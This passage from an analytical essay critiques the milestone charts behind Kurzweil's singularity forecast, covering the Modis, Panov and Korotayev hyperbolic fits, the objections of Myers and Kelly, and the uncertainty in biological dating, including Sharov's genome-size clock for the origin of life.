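The defence is also weakest at the recent end, which matters most for a forecast. The last gap on the Countdown chart is the 14 years from the personal computer to the Web, while on the canonical chart it is the 45 years from nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the internet. The difference comes mostly from the choice of events, because Kurzweil lists the computer and the personal computer separately, whereas Modis has a single cluster around 1950 and then nothing until the internet. A threefold difference is barely noticeable on these axes, but the 14-year gap suggests that change is still speeding up, whereas Modis inferred a slowdown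 from the 45-year gap.

### Cows and moon landings

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the kind of event plotted on the chart. The blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) reproduces a passage in which he observed that the ancestors of cows passed similar taxonomic milestones, keeping pace with the primates through the first few billion years. He asked whether they had also been on course to the Singularity, and whether they still were.

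The labels on the chart support his point. Seven of the 22 are groups in the classification of humans: class Mammalia, the primates, superfamily Hominoidea, family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before it and therefore younger. A zoologist could make a similar sequence for cows, from mammals down to the genus *Bos*, and most of its milestones would also be more recent than the origin of mammals.

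Kurzweil's 2010 reply to Myers addressed a separate criticism, Myers's attack on the idea of working out the brain's design from the genome. In the reply, quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Kurzweil denies having proposed this, says that Myers relied on erroneous press reports of a talk he hadn't attended, and lists the many kinds of brain study he has in mind. This may be a fair correction, but it does not address the problem with the cows.

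Kurzweil comes closest to answering the objection in the book when he claims that the straight line doesn't depend on his own selection of milestones. This doesn't meet the objection, because the other compilers were also interested in how humans came about. The canonical milestones include the first hominoids, the first orangutan, the split between chimpanzees and humans, and the appearance of *Homo sapiens*.

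A better reply would be that human ancestors deserve special attention because only they went on to develop advanced technology. This fits well with Kurzweil's scheme of epochs, in which evolution uses the results of each stage to create the next. But a chart of one lineage chosen for its outcome can't also support his broader claim that exponential growth is "a feature of any evolutionary process". To test that claim, he would need lineages chosen without regard to their outcome, perhaps starting with cows.

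Other critics have asked why certain inventions are missing. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) questions why Kurzweil included arrows and wheels but left out aircraft, nuclear weapons and the Moon landings. (It also objects that art is missing, although "Art, early cities" is one of the labels on page 17.) These omissions don't obviously favour Kurzweil, because every extra recent event shortens the recent gaps. But the order of the gaps also matters. If the chart's computer dates from about 1945 and its personal computer from about 1976, adding the Moon landing of 1969 splits the 31 years between them into gaps of 24 and 7 years. The 14 years from the personal computer to the Web then look like a slowdown, so one defensible addition is enough to reverse the trend at the end of the chart.

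### Extending the line

Soon after the book came out, a blogger complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that the Countdown chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the singularity should therefore be imminent, not forty years away.

Kurzweil replied by email that extending the line is "not valid". He said that a logarithmic time axis can't extend into the future and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. He said a forecaster should use a linear time axis, show that growth is exponential, and check that it isn't close to a limit. For the rate of paradigm shifts, he pointed to another chart in the book, which shows how long communication technologies took to reach mass use.

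He was right about the axis. When gaps shrink in proportion to the time before the present, the line reaches zero at whatever moment the person drawing it calls the present. The same line drawn in 1900 would have put a burst of inventions in 1900. His reply also implies that the Countdown to Singularity chart can't predict a future event. The page 18 version has the axes Kurzweil recommends, but it still fails his test because the points curve sharply instead of forming the straight line of an exponential.

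The chart stops about thirty years before the book's publication for an innocent reason, which is that the Web can't be plotted until it has a successor. But the wait for that successor is still evidence about the pace of change. If the Web dates from about 1990, the wait had already lasted about fifteen years when the book appeared, longer than the previous gap of fourteen years. A chart that includes only completed gaps leaves out such waits and makes the recent pace look faster than it is.

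Modis tried to project future milestones using Kurzweil's statement that the rate of paradigm shifts was reaching the knee of its curve. From world population, US oil production and Moore's law, he estimated that a knee comes at between 3% and 28% of the eventual ceiling, leaving less than a hundredfold growth. Milestones would therefore come faster until the fourth one after the internet, around 2020, when they would be half a year apart, and then slow down. This is one of his weaker arguments, since he had just explained that a knee has no objective position. In his own population example, the knee is at 28% of the ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950 but at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century.

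Kurzweil derived his date of 2045 from his computing curve and repeated it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). The milestone charts are more relevant to his claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. From that doubling rate, he calculates that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. With smooth growth, the total is about 14,800 years.

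The milestones themselves suggest much slower doubling. With the approximate dates above, the last two gaps on the Countdown chart are 31 and 14 years. Their midpoints are a little over twenty years apart, so the pace doubled about every twenty years. On the canonical chart, the gap shrank from 123 years, just after the industrial revolution, to 45 years, just before the internet, or one doubling in about ninety years.

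| Doubling time for the pace of change | Basis | Progress from 2000 to 2100, in years at the 2000 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Kurzweil's stated rate | 14,800 |
| 20 years | Last two gaps on the Countdown chart | 890 |
| 90 years | Canonical milestones since the industrial revolution | 150 |

Two or three gaps are far too few to give a reliable doubling time, and Kurzweil could reasonably prefer his data on technology adoption. If he does, his 20,000-year figure depends on those data alone, because neither set of milestones shows the pace doubling every decade.

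## Hyperbolas fitted to milestone lists by Panov and Korotayev

The intervals between Modis's canonical milestones shrink by a roughly constant factor, so the milestones converge on a calendar date, the singularity. Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow researcher in Big History (the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards), calculated that date by fitting a hyperbola to the milestones. He then did the same for a second list, compiled by the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov. The fits gave 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's.

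### Panov's twenty revolutions

Panov presented his list at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003. He calls the entries biospheric revolutions, or phase transitions, in which one form of life or society replaced another. In the oxygen crisis, for example, cyanobacteria released oxygen, which was poisonous to most older microbes, and organisms that could tolerate it became dominant. The table shows the dates Korotayev used (he took the midpoint wherever Panov gave a range) and the closest match by subject on Modis's list.

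| Panov's revolution | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Closest Modis milestone (years before 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2.5 billion | Origin of life (4 billion) |
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 950 million | Eukaryotes, atmospheric oxygen (2 billion) |
| Cambrian explosion | 550 million | 315 million | Cambrian explosion (430 million) |
| Rise of the reptiles | 235 million | 169 million | First dinosaurs and mammals (210 million) |
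| Rise of the mammals | 66 million | 43.5 million | Extinction of the dinosaurs (54.6 million) |
| Spread of the apes | 22.5 million | 18.1 million | First hominids (28.5 million) |
| Human line separates from apes | 4.4 million | 2.6 million | Chimpanzees and humans diverge (5.1 million) |
| First stone tools | 1.8 million | 1.15 million | First stone tools (2.2 million) |
| Fire | 650,000 | 250,000 | Domestication of fire (325,000) |
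| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 | 275,000 | None |
| Neanderthal culture, burial | 125,000 | 85,000 | Earliest burial (105,700) |
| Advanced hunting tools, art | 40,000 | 29,500 | Rock art (35,800) |
| Farming | 10,500 | 5,000 | Agriculture (11,000) |
| States and writing | 5,500 | 2,850 | Writing, large civilizations (4,907) |
| Iron Age empires, new thinkers | 2,650 | 1,165 | Greek city states, Buddha (2,437) |
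| Start of the Middle Ages | 1,485 | 985 | Fall of Rome, Muslim conquests (1,440) |
| Printing, first manufactures | 500 | 335 | Renaissance, printing (539) |
| Steam and electricity | 165 | 115 | Industrial revolution (225) |
| Information revolution | 50 | 41 | Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy (50) |
| Fall of the Communist bloc, global information | 9 | Unknown | Internet (5) |

Panov plotted the reciprocal of Kurzweil's time to the next event, which is a rate in events per year. The 41 years from 1950 to 1991, for instance, become 0.024 revolutions a year. On a logarithmic axis this only turns Kurzweil's chart upside down, but it makes the hyperbola easier to recognise because the rate rises towards a vertical asymptote.

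Panov did not fit the rates directly. He assumed that each phase is shorter than the one before by a constant factor α, so that

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of revolution n and T is the roughly four billion years that life has existed. He found α = 2.67 and a singularity date of 2004. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, also extended the law backwards and estimated that the chemical evolution leading up to life took five to seven billion years. The Earth was only about half a billion years old when life appeared on his list, so most of that chemistry must have happened elsewhere in the Galaxy if the law holds. Panov clearly regarded the spacing as a law of nature.

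### Korotayev's fits

In his 2018 paper, Korotayev measured time as x, the number of years left before a singularity date t*. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of x and Panov's rate y, and chose the t* that gave the best fit.

| List | Singularity date t* | Fitted curve | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, from the Milky Way onwards | 2029 | y = 2.054/x^1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 2027 | y = 1.886/x^1.01 | 0.9991 |

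Repeating the calculation from the published dates reproduces Korotayev's R² values to within 0.0001 and his constants to within 1%, so his arithmetic is sound. Both exponents are so close to 1 that he rounded them to 1, which makes the curves true hyperbolas. An exponential fits far worse, with an R² of only 0.2755 on Modis's list, according to *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev 2025), which republishes the study with the same dates. Korotayev is right that Kurzweil was wrong to call this pattern exponential.

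Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists at first, including their choice of milestones and dates. The fits changed his mind, especially because the hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960 also gave a date of about 2027. But he adds in a note that he wouldn't take the matching dates too seriously, since there is "a very high degree of coincidence here".

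Korotayev's main argument is that the lists are independent. Modis and Panov didn't know of each other's work, and Korotayev found no source that both had used. Of the 30 works Panov cited in his first Russian version, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Western works in Russian translation and three were in English. Korotayev kept to the Russian version because Panov's later English paper cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis also used. Korotayev also found that only the origin of life had more or less the same name and date on both lists, and that at least seven of Modis's milestones had no parallel on Panov's.

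The lack of shared sources is a strength because it rules out simple copying, but lists drawn from entirely different sources can still follow the same standard outline of the past. These lists overlap much more than Korotayev suggests. Matched by subject, as in the table above, nineteen of Panov's twenty revolutions have a counterpart on Modis's list. Korotayev's best example of a weak match is the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, but even there both lists include the rise of the dinosaurs or reptiles, the extinction of the dinosaurs, the early apes, the split from the apes, stone tools and fire. The dates differ partly because Modis averaged clusters of events.

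The overlap matters most for recent events. Both lists have an event around 1500, an industrial revolution, an event in 1950 and one in the 1990s, and these almost entirely determine t*.

### Why the line is straight

A list of dates produces Korotayev's hyperbola whenever its events are evenly spaced in logarithmic time. Suppose that the time left before t* shrinks by the same factor r from each event to the next. If an event has x years left, its successor has x/r, and the gap between them is

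x − x/r = x(r − 1)/r

The rate is one divided by the gap, so

y = C/x = C/(t* − t), with C = r/(r − 1)

This is exact, whatever the events are. With r = 2, events 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before t* have gaps of 400, 200 and 100 years, so the rates are 1/400, 1/200 and 1/100, or 2/x each time. An exponent of 1 therefore means only that the spacing factor doesn't drift over time, and C reflects how densely the compiler picked events. C = 2.054 corresponds to r = 1.95, or about one event each time the remaining time halves.

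Korotayev finds it impressive that C is 2.1 for Modis's list and 1.9 for Panov's, but the values are this close partly because the fitted exponents differ. Panov's exponent is 1.01, and at four billion years the extra 0.01 changes the result by about a quarter. With both exponents set to exactly 1, C is 1.97 for Modis and 1.67 for Panov. The time left until the singularity shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 per event on Modis's list and 2.7 on Panov's, mainly because Panov kept fewer events. If the spacing were a natural pattern rather than a result of which events were chosen, the two factors should agree. C also depends on where in the gap between events the rate is plotted. Korotayev plots it at the start, and he notes that using the midpoint gives a C for Panov's list closer to 1 than to 2.

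In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) fitted a slowing hyperbola to the phases of the early universe, with x now meaning the time since the Big Bang. He got y = 0.549/x^0.998 with an R² of 0.999996. The phases lengthen so quickly that each one takes up almost all the time from the Big Bang to its own end. The value of x at a phase's midpoint is therefore about half the phase's length, and the rate there is necessarily about 0.5/x. In the table of phases, the rate multiplied by the time is about 0.5 for nearly every phase, and the departures are mainly in the last few.

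The paper acknowledges that the correlation "seems too good" and follows from the definition of the rate, "independent of the data". As a better test, it proposes plotting the logarithm of time against event number. Ten cosmic events then give an R² of 0.97, not far above the average of about 0.92 for ten random dates put in order. The abstract still describes the 0.999996 fit as astonishingly accurate and presents it alongside the fits to the Modis and Panov lists, which use the same definition of the rate.

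### What random dates would give

The Modis and Panov lists are less extreme, because each gap is only part of the time left, but the same variable is still on both axes. If the next event leaves a fraction f of the remaining time, the gap is x(1 − f), and

log y = −log x − log(1 − f)

The first term on the right is the horizontal coordinate with its sign reversed. Only the second term can move a point off the line, and it is small unless two events are very close together, whereas x spans eight orders of magnitude, from ten billion years to less than a hundred.

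Suppose that dates fall at random in logarithmic time, with the same average density as Modis's. The variance of the natural logarithm of 1 − f is then ψ′(1) − ψ′(1 + 1/ln 2.11) = 1.64 − 0.53 = 1.11, where ψ′ is a standard function called the trigamma function. The standard deviation is 0.46 orders of magnitude, so a typical point is off the line by a factor of nearly three. The standard deviation of log x is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which gives

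R² ≈ 1 − 0.46²/2.5² ≈ 0.97

A fit with an R² of 0.97 on these axes is therefore no evidence of a law. But the points in the real lists typically differ from the fitted curve by a factor of only 1.2, or 0.08 orders of magnitude, which raises R² to 0.999. Random dates would almost never be so regular, so the regularity needs an explanation.

One explanation is that the compilers spaced the events. Dividing logarithmic time into equal buckets and drawing one random date from each raises R² to about 0.995. Averaging two random dates per bucket gives about 0.9985, and averaging three gives about 0.999. Modis averaged the dates within buckets that widened going back in time, though his buckets weren't exactly equal and his dates weren't random. His R² of 0.9989 is about what his method would produce from dates with no pattern beyond being spread over logarithmic time.

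Panov didn't average clusters, so the regularity of his list must have another source. About fifteen of his twenty revolutions mark the start of a standard period or culture, such as the Palaeozoic, the Mesozoic, the Neolithic or the Middle Ages. Geologists, archaeologists and historians divide the past more finely where they have more evidence, and periods much longer or shorter than their neighbours are awkward to use. A list of period boundaries is therefore likely to be fairly evenly spaced in logarithmic time before anyone fits a curve to it.

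Other compilers space their dates even more regularly. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* lists 18 changes in energy use, starting 15 billion, 5 billion, 1.5 billion and 500 million years ago and ending 500, 150 and 50 years ago. Every date is 15 or 5 times a power of ten. The paper reasonably offers the list as one possible way to organise the past, but a hyperbola would fit it almost perfectly because of how the dates were chosen.

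The other explanation is that history really follows a hyperbola. Korotayev's proposed mechanism is that a more complex system makes its next jump in complexity sooner, so when the rate of change doubles, it grows four times as fast. He also cites Alexey Fomin's finding that world population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between successive revolutions in the human part of Panov's list, close to Panov's α of 2.67. This match adds little support, because if population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), it grows by a factor of α whenever the time left until t* shrinks by that factor. Any dates spaced this way would show the same agreement, whether or not anything important happened on them.

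Korotayev's 2024 comparison with world energy production is more promising because other people measured the production. In estimates that John Holdren published in 1991, production grew roughly as 1/x², again with t* = 2027. This is evidence of accelerating growth in the industrial era, but it can't show that the milestones of the previous four billion years follow a law.

The evidence so far favours the compilers' habits as the explanation for the high R², because averaging and standard periods would produce it even without a law of history. This doesn't rule out such a law, and events that people consider important do become more frequent towards the present. Testing the law would require a rule for choosing events that was fixed in advance and applied equally to every period, which neither list has.

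### How recent events fix the date

Korotayev gives no interval for t* in either the 2018 or the 2024 paper. He describes the exponent's departure from 1 as well within the margin of error, but doesn't print the margin. Refitting the line with other singularity dates shows how little the fit depends on them:

| Assumed singularity date | R², Modis | R², Panov |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9988 | 0.9989 |
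| Korotayev's date (2029 or 2027) | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |
| 2100 | 0.9984 | 0.9985 |

These lines would be almost impossible to tell apart on the chart. Moving t* from 2010 to 2100 makes no visible difference to a milestone a million years ago. Of the 26 points from Modis's list, only the four from the Renaissance onwards shift by more than about 6%. A typical point is 20% off the line to begin with.

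A standard F-test on Modis's dates gives a 95% interval for t* of about 2003 to 2073. This assumes that the fit's errors are independent and that the list is the right one, so the real uncertainty is larger. Leaving out the last gap, the 45 years from nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the internet, moves the best-fit date from about 2029 to about 2005. Adding the milestone that Modis later assigned to AI, in 2023, moves it to the late 2040s. Adding or removing one recent event can therefore shift the date by about twenty years, and the earlier milestones, which span four billion years, add almost no constraint.

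The method matters as much. Panov got 2004 from his own list, while Korotayev got 2027 from it. Korotayev mentions two other calculations based on historical turning points. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko got 1981, and in 1909, the American historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Given this much variation, the closeness of 2027 and 2029 is partly luck and partly a result of the recent events that the lists share.

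Korotayev interprets these singularity dates as the approximate time of an inflection point, after which the pace of global change gradually declines, rather than as the time of an actual singularity. He argues that a hyperbola can't continue to t*, so the trend must break before then, and that it probably already has. He draws an analogy with world population, which left its hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before von Foerster's date, and whose growth has slowed since.

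The first step of this argument is sound, since no real quantity becomes infinite. The second step doesn't follow from the milestones, because the hyperbola he fitted to them has no inflection point and accelerates all the way to t*. His evidence for a slowdown comes from population, economic growth and studies of innovation. The uncertainty in t* also makes it a poor deadline for the break, since a trend with t* in 2070 could continue for decades after one with t* in 2010 had to stop.

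Recent years are evidence against the 2029 curve, taken literally. After the internet in 1995, the curve implies milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, and a fourth by about the middle of 2026. Modis counts one, in 2023. This fits the slowdown Korotayev expects and a hyperbola with a singularity in the late 2040s equally well.

### Would every century have seen a singularity?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more general objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006. He discussed the extended version of Kurzweil's Countdown chart from Washington Monthly, on which major inventions now arrive about a week apart. Kelly argued that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800, and a chart drawn when cities first appeared would have shown one then. He concluded that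 the singularity is a "phantom" that appears whenever people look back on accelerating change.

Kelly is right about the Countdown chart, because its time axis counts back from the present. But his explanation is muddled, because he treats the straight line on two logarithmic axes as exponential growth. An exponential looks equally steep from every point, but a hyperbola goes to infinity at a specific date, t*, which a forecaster can estimate without assuming that it is the present.

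Modis's list allows a rough test of the Franklin example. Fitting only the milestones up to the industrial revolution, which Modis dates to 1775, gives a best estimate of around 2130 for the singularity. The 95% interval begins in the 1860s and extends for centuries, so it excludes 1800 but few dates after the 1860s. From these data, Franklin would have learned almost nothing about when the singularity would occur, but he wouldn't have concluded that it had already arrived.

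This test is biased toward the hyperbola, however, because Modis compiled the milestone list around 2000. A compiler in 1800 would have known the eighteenth century in detail and would probably have included several events from it, just as Modis included several from the twentieth. Each of those events would have moved t* closer to 1800. Kelly's objection is therefore stronger against milestone lists, whose compilers choose events from their own place in time, than against measured quantities. Slate Star Codex's *1960* makes the opposite claim about economic output, that an Egyptian, a Roman and a Victorian with good data would all have predicted the early twenty-first century.

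Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly within months in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He again rejected extending the chart, partly for Kelly's reasons, and added that his singularity was never a point of infinite growth. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. He also agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that its effects do not. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more lives.

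This is a good answer to the claim that no point on an exponential matters more than another. It also means Kurzweil needs a measured quantity, such as computing power, and a level at which it becomes transformative, and the milestone lists contain neither.

Kelly's essay later appeared on Substack. In early 2026, a reader objected there that his argument works for smooth growth but not for phase transitions, in which the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. A commenter who appears to be Kelly agreed and admitted conflating the two ideas, adding that such a transition could come "any day now", long before any singularity.

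## Dates and error ranges in the biological record

Modis, Panov and Kurzweil gave each biological milestone a single date. The geologists and biologists who date these milestones usually report a range or only a minimum age, and what the range covers depends on the dating method.

### Rocks, fossils and molecular clocks

Radiometric dating measures the age of a rock from radioactive decay. When a mineral grain forms, it traps atoms of a radioactive isotope, which then turn into another element at a known rate. If P is the number of original atoms left and D is the number that have decayed, then

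age = (half-life / ln 2) × ln(1 + D/P)

When half the parent atoms in a grain have decayed, it holds equal numbers of daughter and parent atoms (D = P) and is one half-life old. The reported range is small and mostly reflects measurement error. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) uses South African rocks at least 2,954 ± 9 million years old and the impact that formed the Moon, 4,510 ± 10 million years ago. Both errors are about 0.3% or less. Geologists can seldom date a fossil-bearing sediment directly, so they date volcanic layers above and below it, and the fossil's age lies between those dates.

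The oldest known fossil of a group gives only a minimum age for the group, because earlier members may have left no fossils, or none that anyone has found. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* describes a simulation in which a group grew from one species to 48 living ones over 16 average species lifetimes, with about 330 species dying out along the way. In a random sample of 3% of the extinct species, the oldest was typically five species lifetimes younger than the group, so the sample missed about the first 30% of the group's history. Radiometric error bars on the oldest fossil don't include this gap.

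A molecular clock estimates when living species separated by counting the differences in their DNA or proteins and converting the count into time. Suppose two species differ at 10% of sites, and fossils show that their ancestors separated 100 million years ago, a date called the calibration. Each lineage has then changed at about 0.05% of its sites per million years. At that rate, two other species that differ at 6% of sites separated about 60 million years ago. Modern "relaxed" clocks let the rate vary between lineages, treat each calibration as a range, and produce a 95% interval for the date. The interval depends on the calibrations and the model of changing rates being right.

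According to *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, molecular clocks tend to date events too early and fossils tend to date them too late. Using both can therefore bracket an event's date, but if a list takes some dates from clocks and others from fossils, the intervals between events will be biased.

### The papers behind the Countdown chart

Some of the papers on Kurzweil's source list state their limits. For the origin of life, *Countdown to Singularity* cites a 1999 paper whose title gives the age of the rocks as ">3700-Ma", or more than 3.7 billion years. It also cites a 2004 paper on traces of life in ancient lava. *Earth before life* (Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever, 2014) cites the same lava paper for a date of around 3.5 billion years. The 200-million-year difference is only a tenth of the first gap on Kurzweil's chart, but the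 3.7-billion-year figure is a minimum, so the true difference could be larger.

The list also includes a 2002 paper by Simon Tavaré and colleagues on the last common ancestor of living primates. The oldest fossil from this group is about 55 million years old. Because fewer than 7% of primate species are known from fossils, Tavaré's team modelled how many early species were missing. Their mean estimate of the ancestor's age was 81.5 million years. Bower reported in *Older Ancestors* that palaeontologists generally favoured 65 million years and geneticists 90 million.

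Later work hasn't converged on Tavaré's figure. *Macroevolutionary Dynamics and Historical Biogeography of Primate Diversification* puts the ancestor at 71 to 63 million years ago, and *Primate phylogenomics uncovers multiple rapid radiations and ancient interspecific introgression* puts it at 61.7 million. The second paper used a maximum age of 65.8 million years for the ancestor, which it says probably made its date younger. It also notes that another study, which got about 64 million, used the same maximum. The two results therefore agree partly because they share this assumption.

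If the next milestone, the apes, is dated to 22.5 million years ago, as in Panov, the gap between the first primates and the apes is 33 million years using the oldest primate fossil and 59 million using Tavaré's estimate. The difference would barely show on Kurzweil's axes. On Modis's list, the choice could move the primates to a different milestone. If dated to 81.5 million years ago, they would drop out of his asteroid cluster, and the cluster's average date would move from 54.6 million years ago towards 66 million.

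The dates for eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, are even less settled. Blair Hedges, who co-wrote the 2004 paper on Kurzweil's list, also co-wrote *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* (Craig, Kumar and Hedges, 2023), which reported that molecular clock studies had still not reached a consensus, with key dates ranging from 2.1 billion to 910 million years ago. *A molecular timescale for eukaryote evolution* dates the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to between 2.39 and 1.96 billion years ago. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, from December 2025, dates the same ancestor to between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them leaves out an important source of error. The 2025 paper attributes such disagreements to differences in the sequences, clock models and calibrations.

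The definition of the milestone adds more uncertainty. In the 2025 paper, the lineage that led to the eukaryotic nucleus separated from its relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago, more than a billion years before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. A list maker could reasonably call either event the origin of eukaryotes. The same problem affects mammals, for which Marzban and colleagues cite 225 million years from fossils and around 100 million from clocks. A clock should not give a younger date than a fossil of the same group, so the early fossils probably come from extinct branches, whereas the clock dates an ancestor of living mammals.

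### New dates in the canonical list

Kurzweil's sources for *Homo sapiens* include a web page that describes 160,000-year-old Ethiopian fossils as the first of the species. In 2017, researchers announced fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco that are about 300,000 years old, which nearly doubled the species' minimum age. In 2025, a paper in *Nature* presented evidence that people were making fire at Barnham in England about 400,000 years ago. People may have used fire long before they could make it.

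Moody and colleagues dated the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, the organism from which all living cells descend, using five pairs of genes produced by duplications before LUCA lived. Both copies of a gene passed through the same later splits between species, so they could apply each fossil calibration twice. Their two clock models gave ranges of 4.18 to 4.33 billion and 4.09 to 4.32 billion years ago, and their broadest range was 3.94 to 4.52 billion. They didn't allow dates much earlier than the Moon-forming impact, because they assumed that it had sterilised the Earth.

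The next table puts these dates into Modis's canonical list. It uses 4.2 billion years ago for LUCA, although life itself must be older. For eukaryotes, it uses the midpoint of the 2025 interval, and for multicellular life, the date of 1.6-billion-year-old fossils that seem to be red algae. All other canonical dates stay the same.

| Milestone | Canonical date (years ago) | Newer date (years ago) | Canonical gap to next (years) | New gap to next (years) |
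|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 4.2 billion | 2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Eukaryotes | 2 billion | 1.74 billion | 1 billion | 135 million |
| Multicellular life | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 570 million | 1.2 billion |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 300,000 | 230,000 | 100,000 |
| Fire | 325,000 | 400,000 | 125,000 | 100,000 |

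Fire now comes before *Homo sapiens*, as it does in Modis's own revised list. In the canonical list, the gaps from stone tools onwards shrink by a factor of seven and then by a factor of about two. With the new dates, they shrink by a factor of eighteen and then not at all. The new gaps are also very uncertain. A 10% error in the date of fire-making would change the 100,000-year gap between it and *Homo sapiens* by 40%, and an older fossil of *Homo sapiens* could reverse the order again.

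The early gaps change even more. They used to shrink steadily, from 2 billion years to 1 billion to 570 million, but now the middle one is by far the shortest. This is partly the result of subtracting a fossil date from a clock date. Using the older clock interval for eukaryotes makes the middle gap about 570 million years, still less than half of the next gap.

The new dates would not move Korotayev's singularity date much, because the last few milestones determine it, but they do weaken the regularity that impressed him. His curve implies a gap of about 900 million years between the eukaryotes and the next milestone, and the new gap is less than a sixth of that. The R² on Modis's list falls from 0.9989 to about 0.994. That is slightly lower than the R² from dividing logarithmic time into equal buckets and picking one random date from each.

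### Extrapolating to an origin before the Earth

In *Life Before Earth* (2013), the geneticist Alexei Sharov and the theoretical biologist Richard Gordon used a biological trend line to date the origin of life, for which they had no fossils. They argued that life began 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago, roughly five billion years before the Earth formed. Their five data points come from Sharov's *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006).

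| Group | Date used (years ago) | Functional genome (base pairs) | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) | 3.5 billion | 500,000 | Smallest known genome |
| Eukaryotes | 2.3 to 1.8 billion | 2.9 million | Smallest known genome, a parasite's |
| Worms | 1 billion | 73 million | About 75% of a roundworm's genome |
| Fish | 500 million | 130 million | A third of a pufferfish's genome |
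| Mammals | About 125 million | 480 million | 15% of a mammal's genome |

Sharov counted only functional DNA without repeats, because total genome size is a poor guide to complexity. Some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans. His fitted line is

log₁₀(genome size) = 8.64 − 0.89t

where t is billions of years before the present. A single base pair has a logarithm of zero, and the line reaches zero at t = 8.64/0.89 = 9.7.

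This slope means that the functional genome doubles every 338 million years. Sharov and Gordon give a doubling time of 376 million years, which doesn't fit their own result. The line rises by 28.7 doublings from one base pair to the present, which would take 10.8 billion years at 376 million years per doubling.

The stated error comes from a sensitivity test. Sharov moved the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and by a factor of two in genome size, and found that the origin could lie anywhere from 7 to 13 billion years ago. The test leaves the other three points alone and assumes a constant growth rate. Refitting the line shows how much various other choices matter:

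| Change to the calculation | Resulting origin of life (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| 80% of the mammalian genome is functional | 8.8 |
| 5% of the mammalian genome is functional | 10.4 |
| Thale cress, a flowering plant, added as a sixth point | 10.0 |
| Eukaryotes moved to 1.74 billion years ago | 9.6 |
| Prokaryotes left out | 7.9 |
| LUCA, as Moody and colleagues reconstruct it, in place of the prokaryotes | 15.3 |
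| Bacteria's own growth rate applied before 3.5 billion years ago | 17.8 |

Both percentages for mammals come from published work that Sharov, or Sharov and Gordon, discuss. The 5% is the share of the genome that stays the same across species, and the 80% is a finding about human noncoding DNA. Using either one shifts the estimated date of origin by about a billion years or less, well within the stated error.

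The harshest criticism has been about which groups were included. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, endorsed P. Z. Myers's charge of cherry-picking and called it a "fatal blow", because plants and fungi would "completely scramble" the result. Sharov had already explained in 2006 that he left plants out because their genomes contain many duplicates and because he wanted to trace the fastest-growing lineages. Total genome sizes would scramble the line, but Sharov used functional DNA, and he estimated that thale cress has about a third as much of it as a mammal. Adding thale cress changes the estimated date by only 300 million years, so the omission of plants isn't fatal.

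Marzban and colleagues concentrated on the statistics. Random errors in the dates flatten a fitted line, and a flatter line takes longer to reach one base pair, so ignoring them makes life look too old. The correction is to multiply the slope by

λ = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

where σ_w is the typical dating error and σ_b is the spread of the five dates. With rough values of 0.5 and 1.36 billion years, λ is 1.14 and the estimate falls by about a billion years, to 8.5 billion. For the line itself to reach one base pair 4.5 billion years ago, λ would have to be 2.7, which implies a typical dating error of 1.8 billion years.

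Their claim that the data allow an origin on Earth therefore depends on a 95% prediction interval whose edge just reaches 4.5 billion years. This interval is surprisingly wide. For the present day, it extends down to a genome of about 100,000 base pairs, although the nearest data point is at 480 million. The last term of their variance formula probably explains the width. They attribute this term to dating errors, but as printed it contains σ_b² where σ_w² seems to belong, so it would remain large even if every date were exact. With σ_w² there, the interval begins at roughly six billion years and no longer includes the age of the Earth.

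Dating errors alone are therefore not enough to place the origin of life on Earth. The result depends mostly on whether genomes grew at the same rate before the first data point as after it. *Genome increase as a clock* was published with its reviews and Sharov's replies, and most of the dispute in them is about this assumption.

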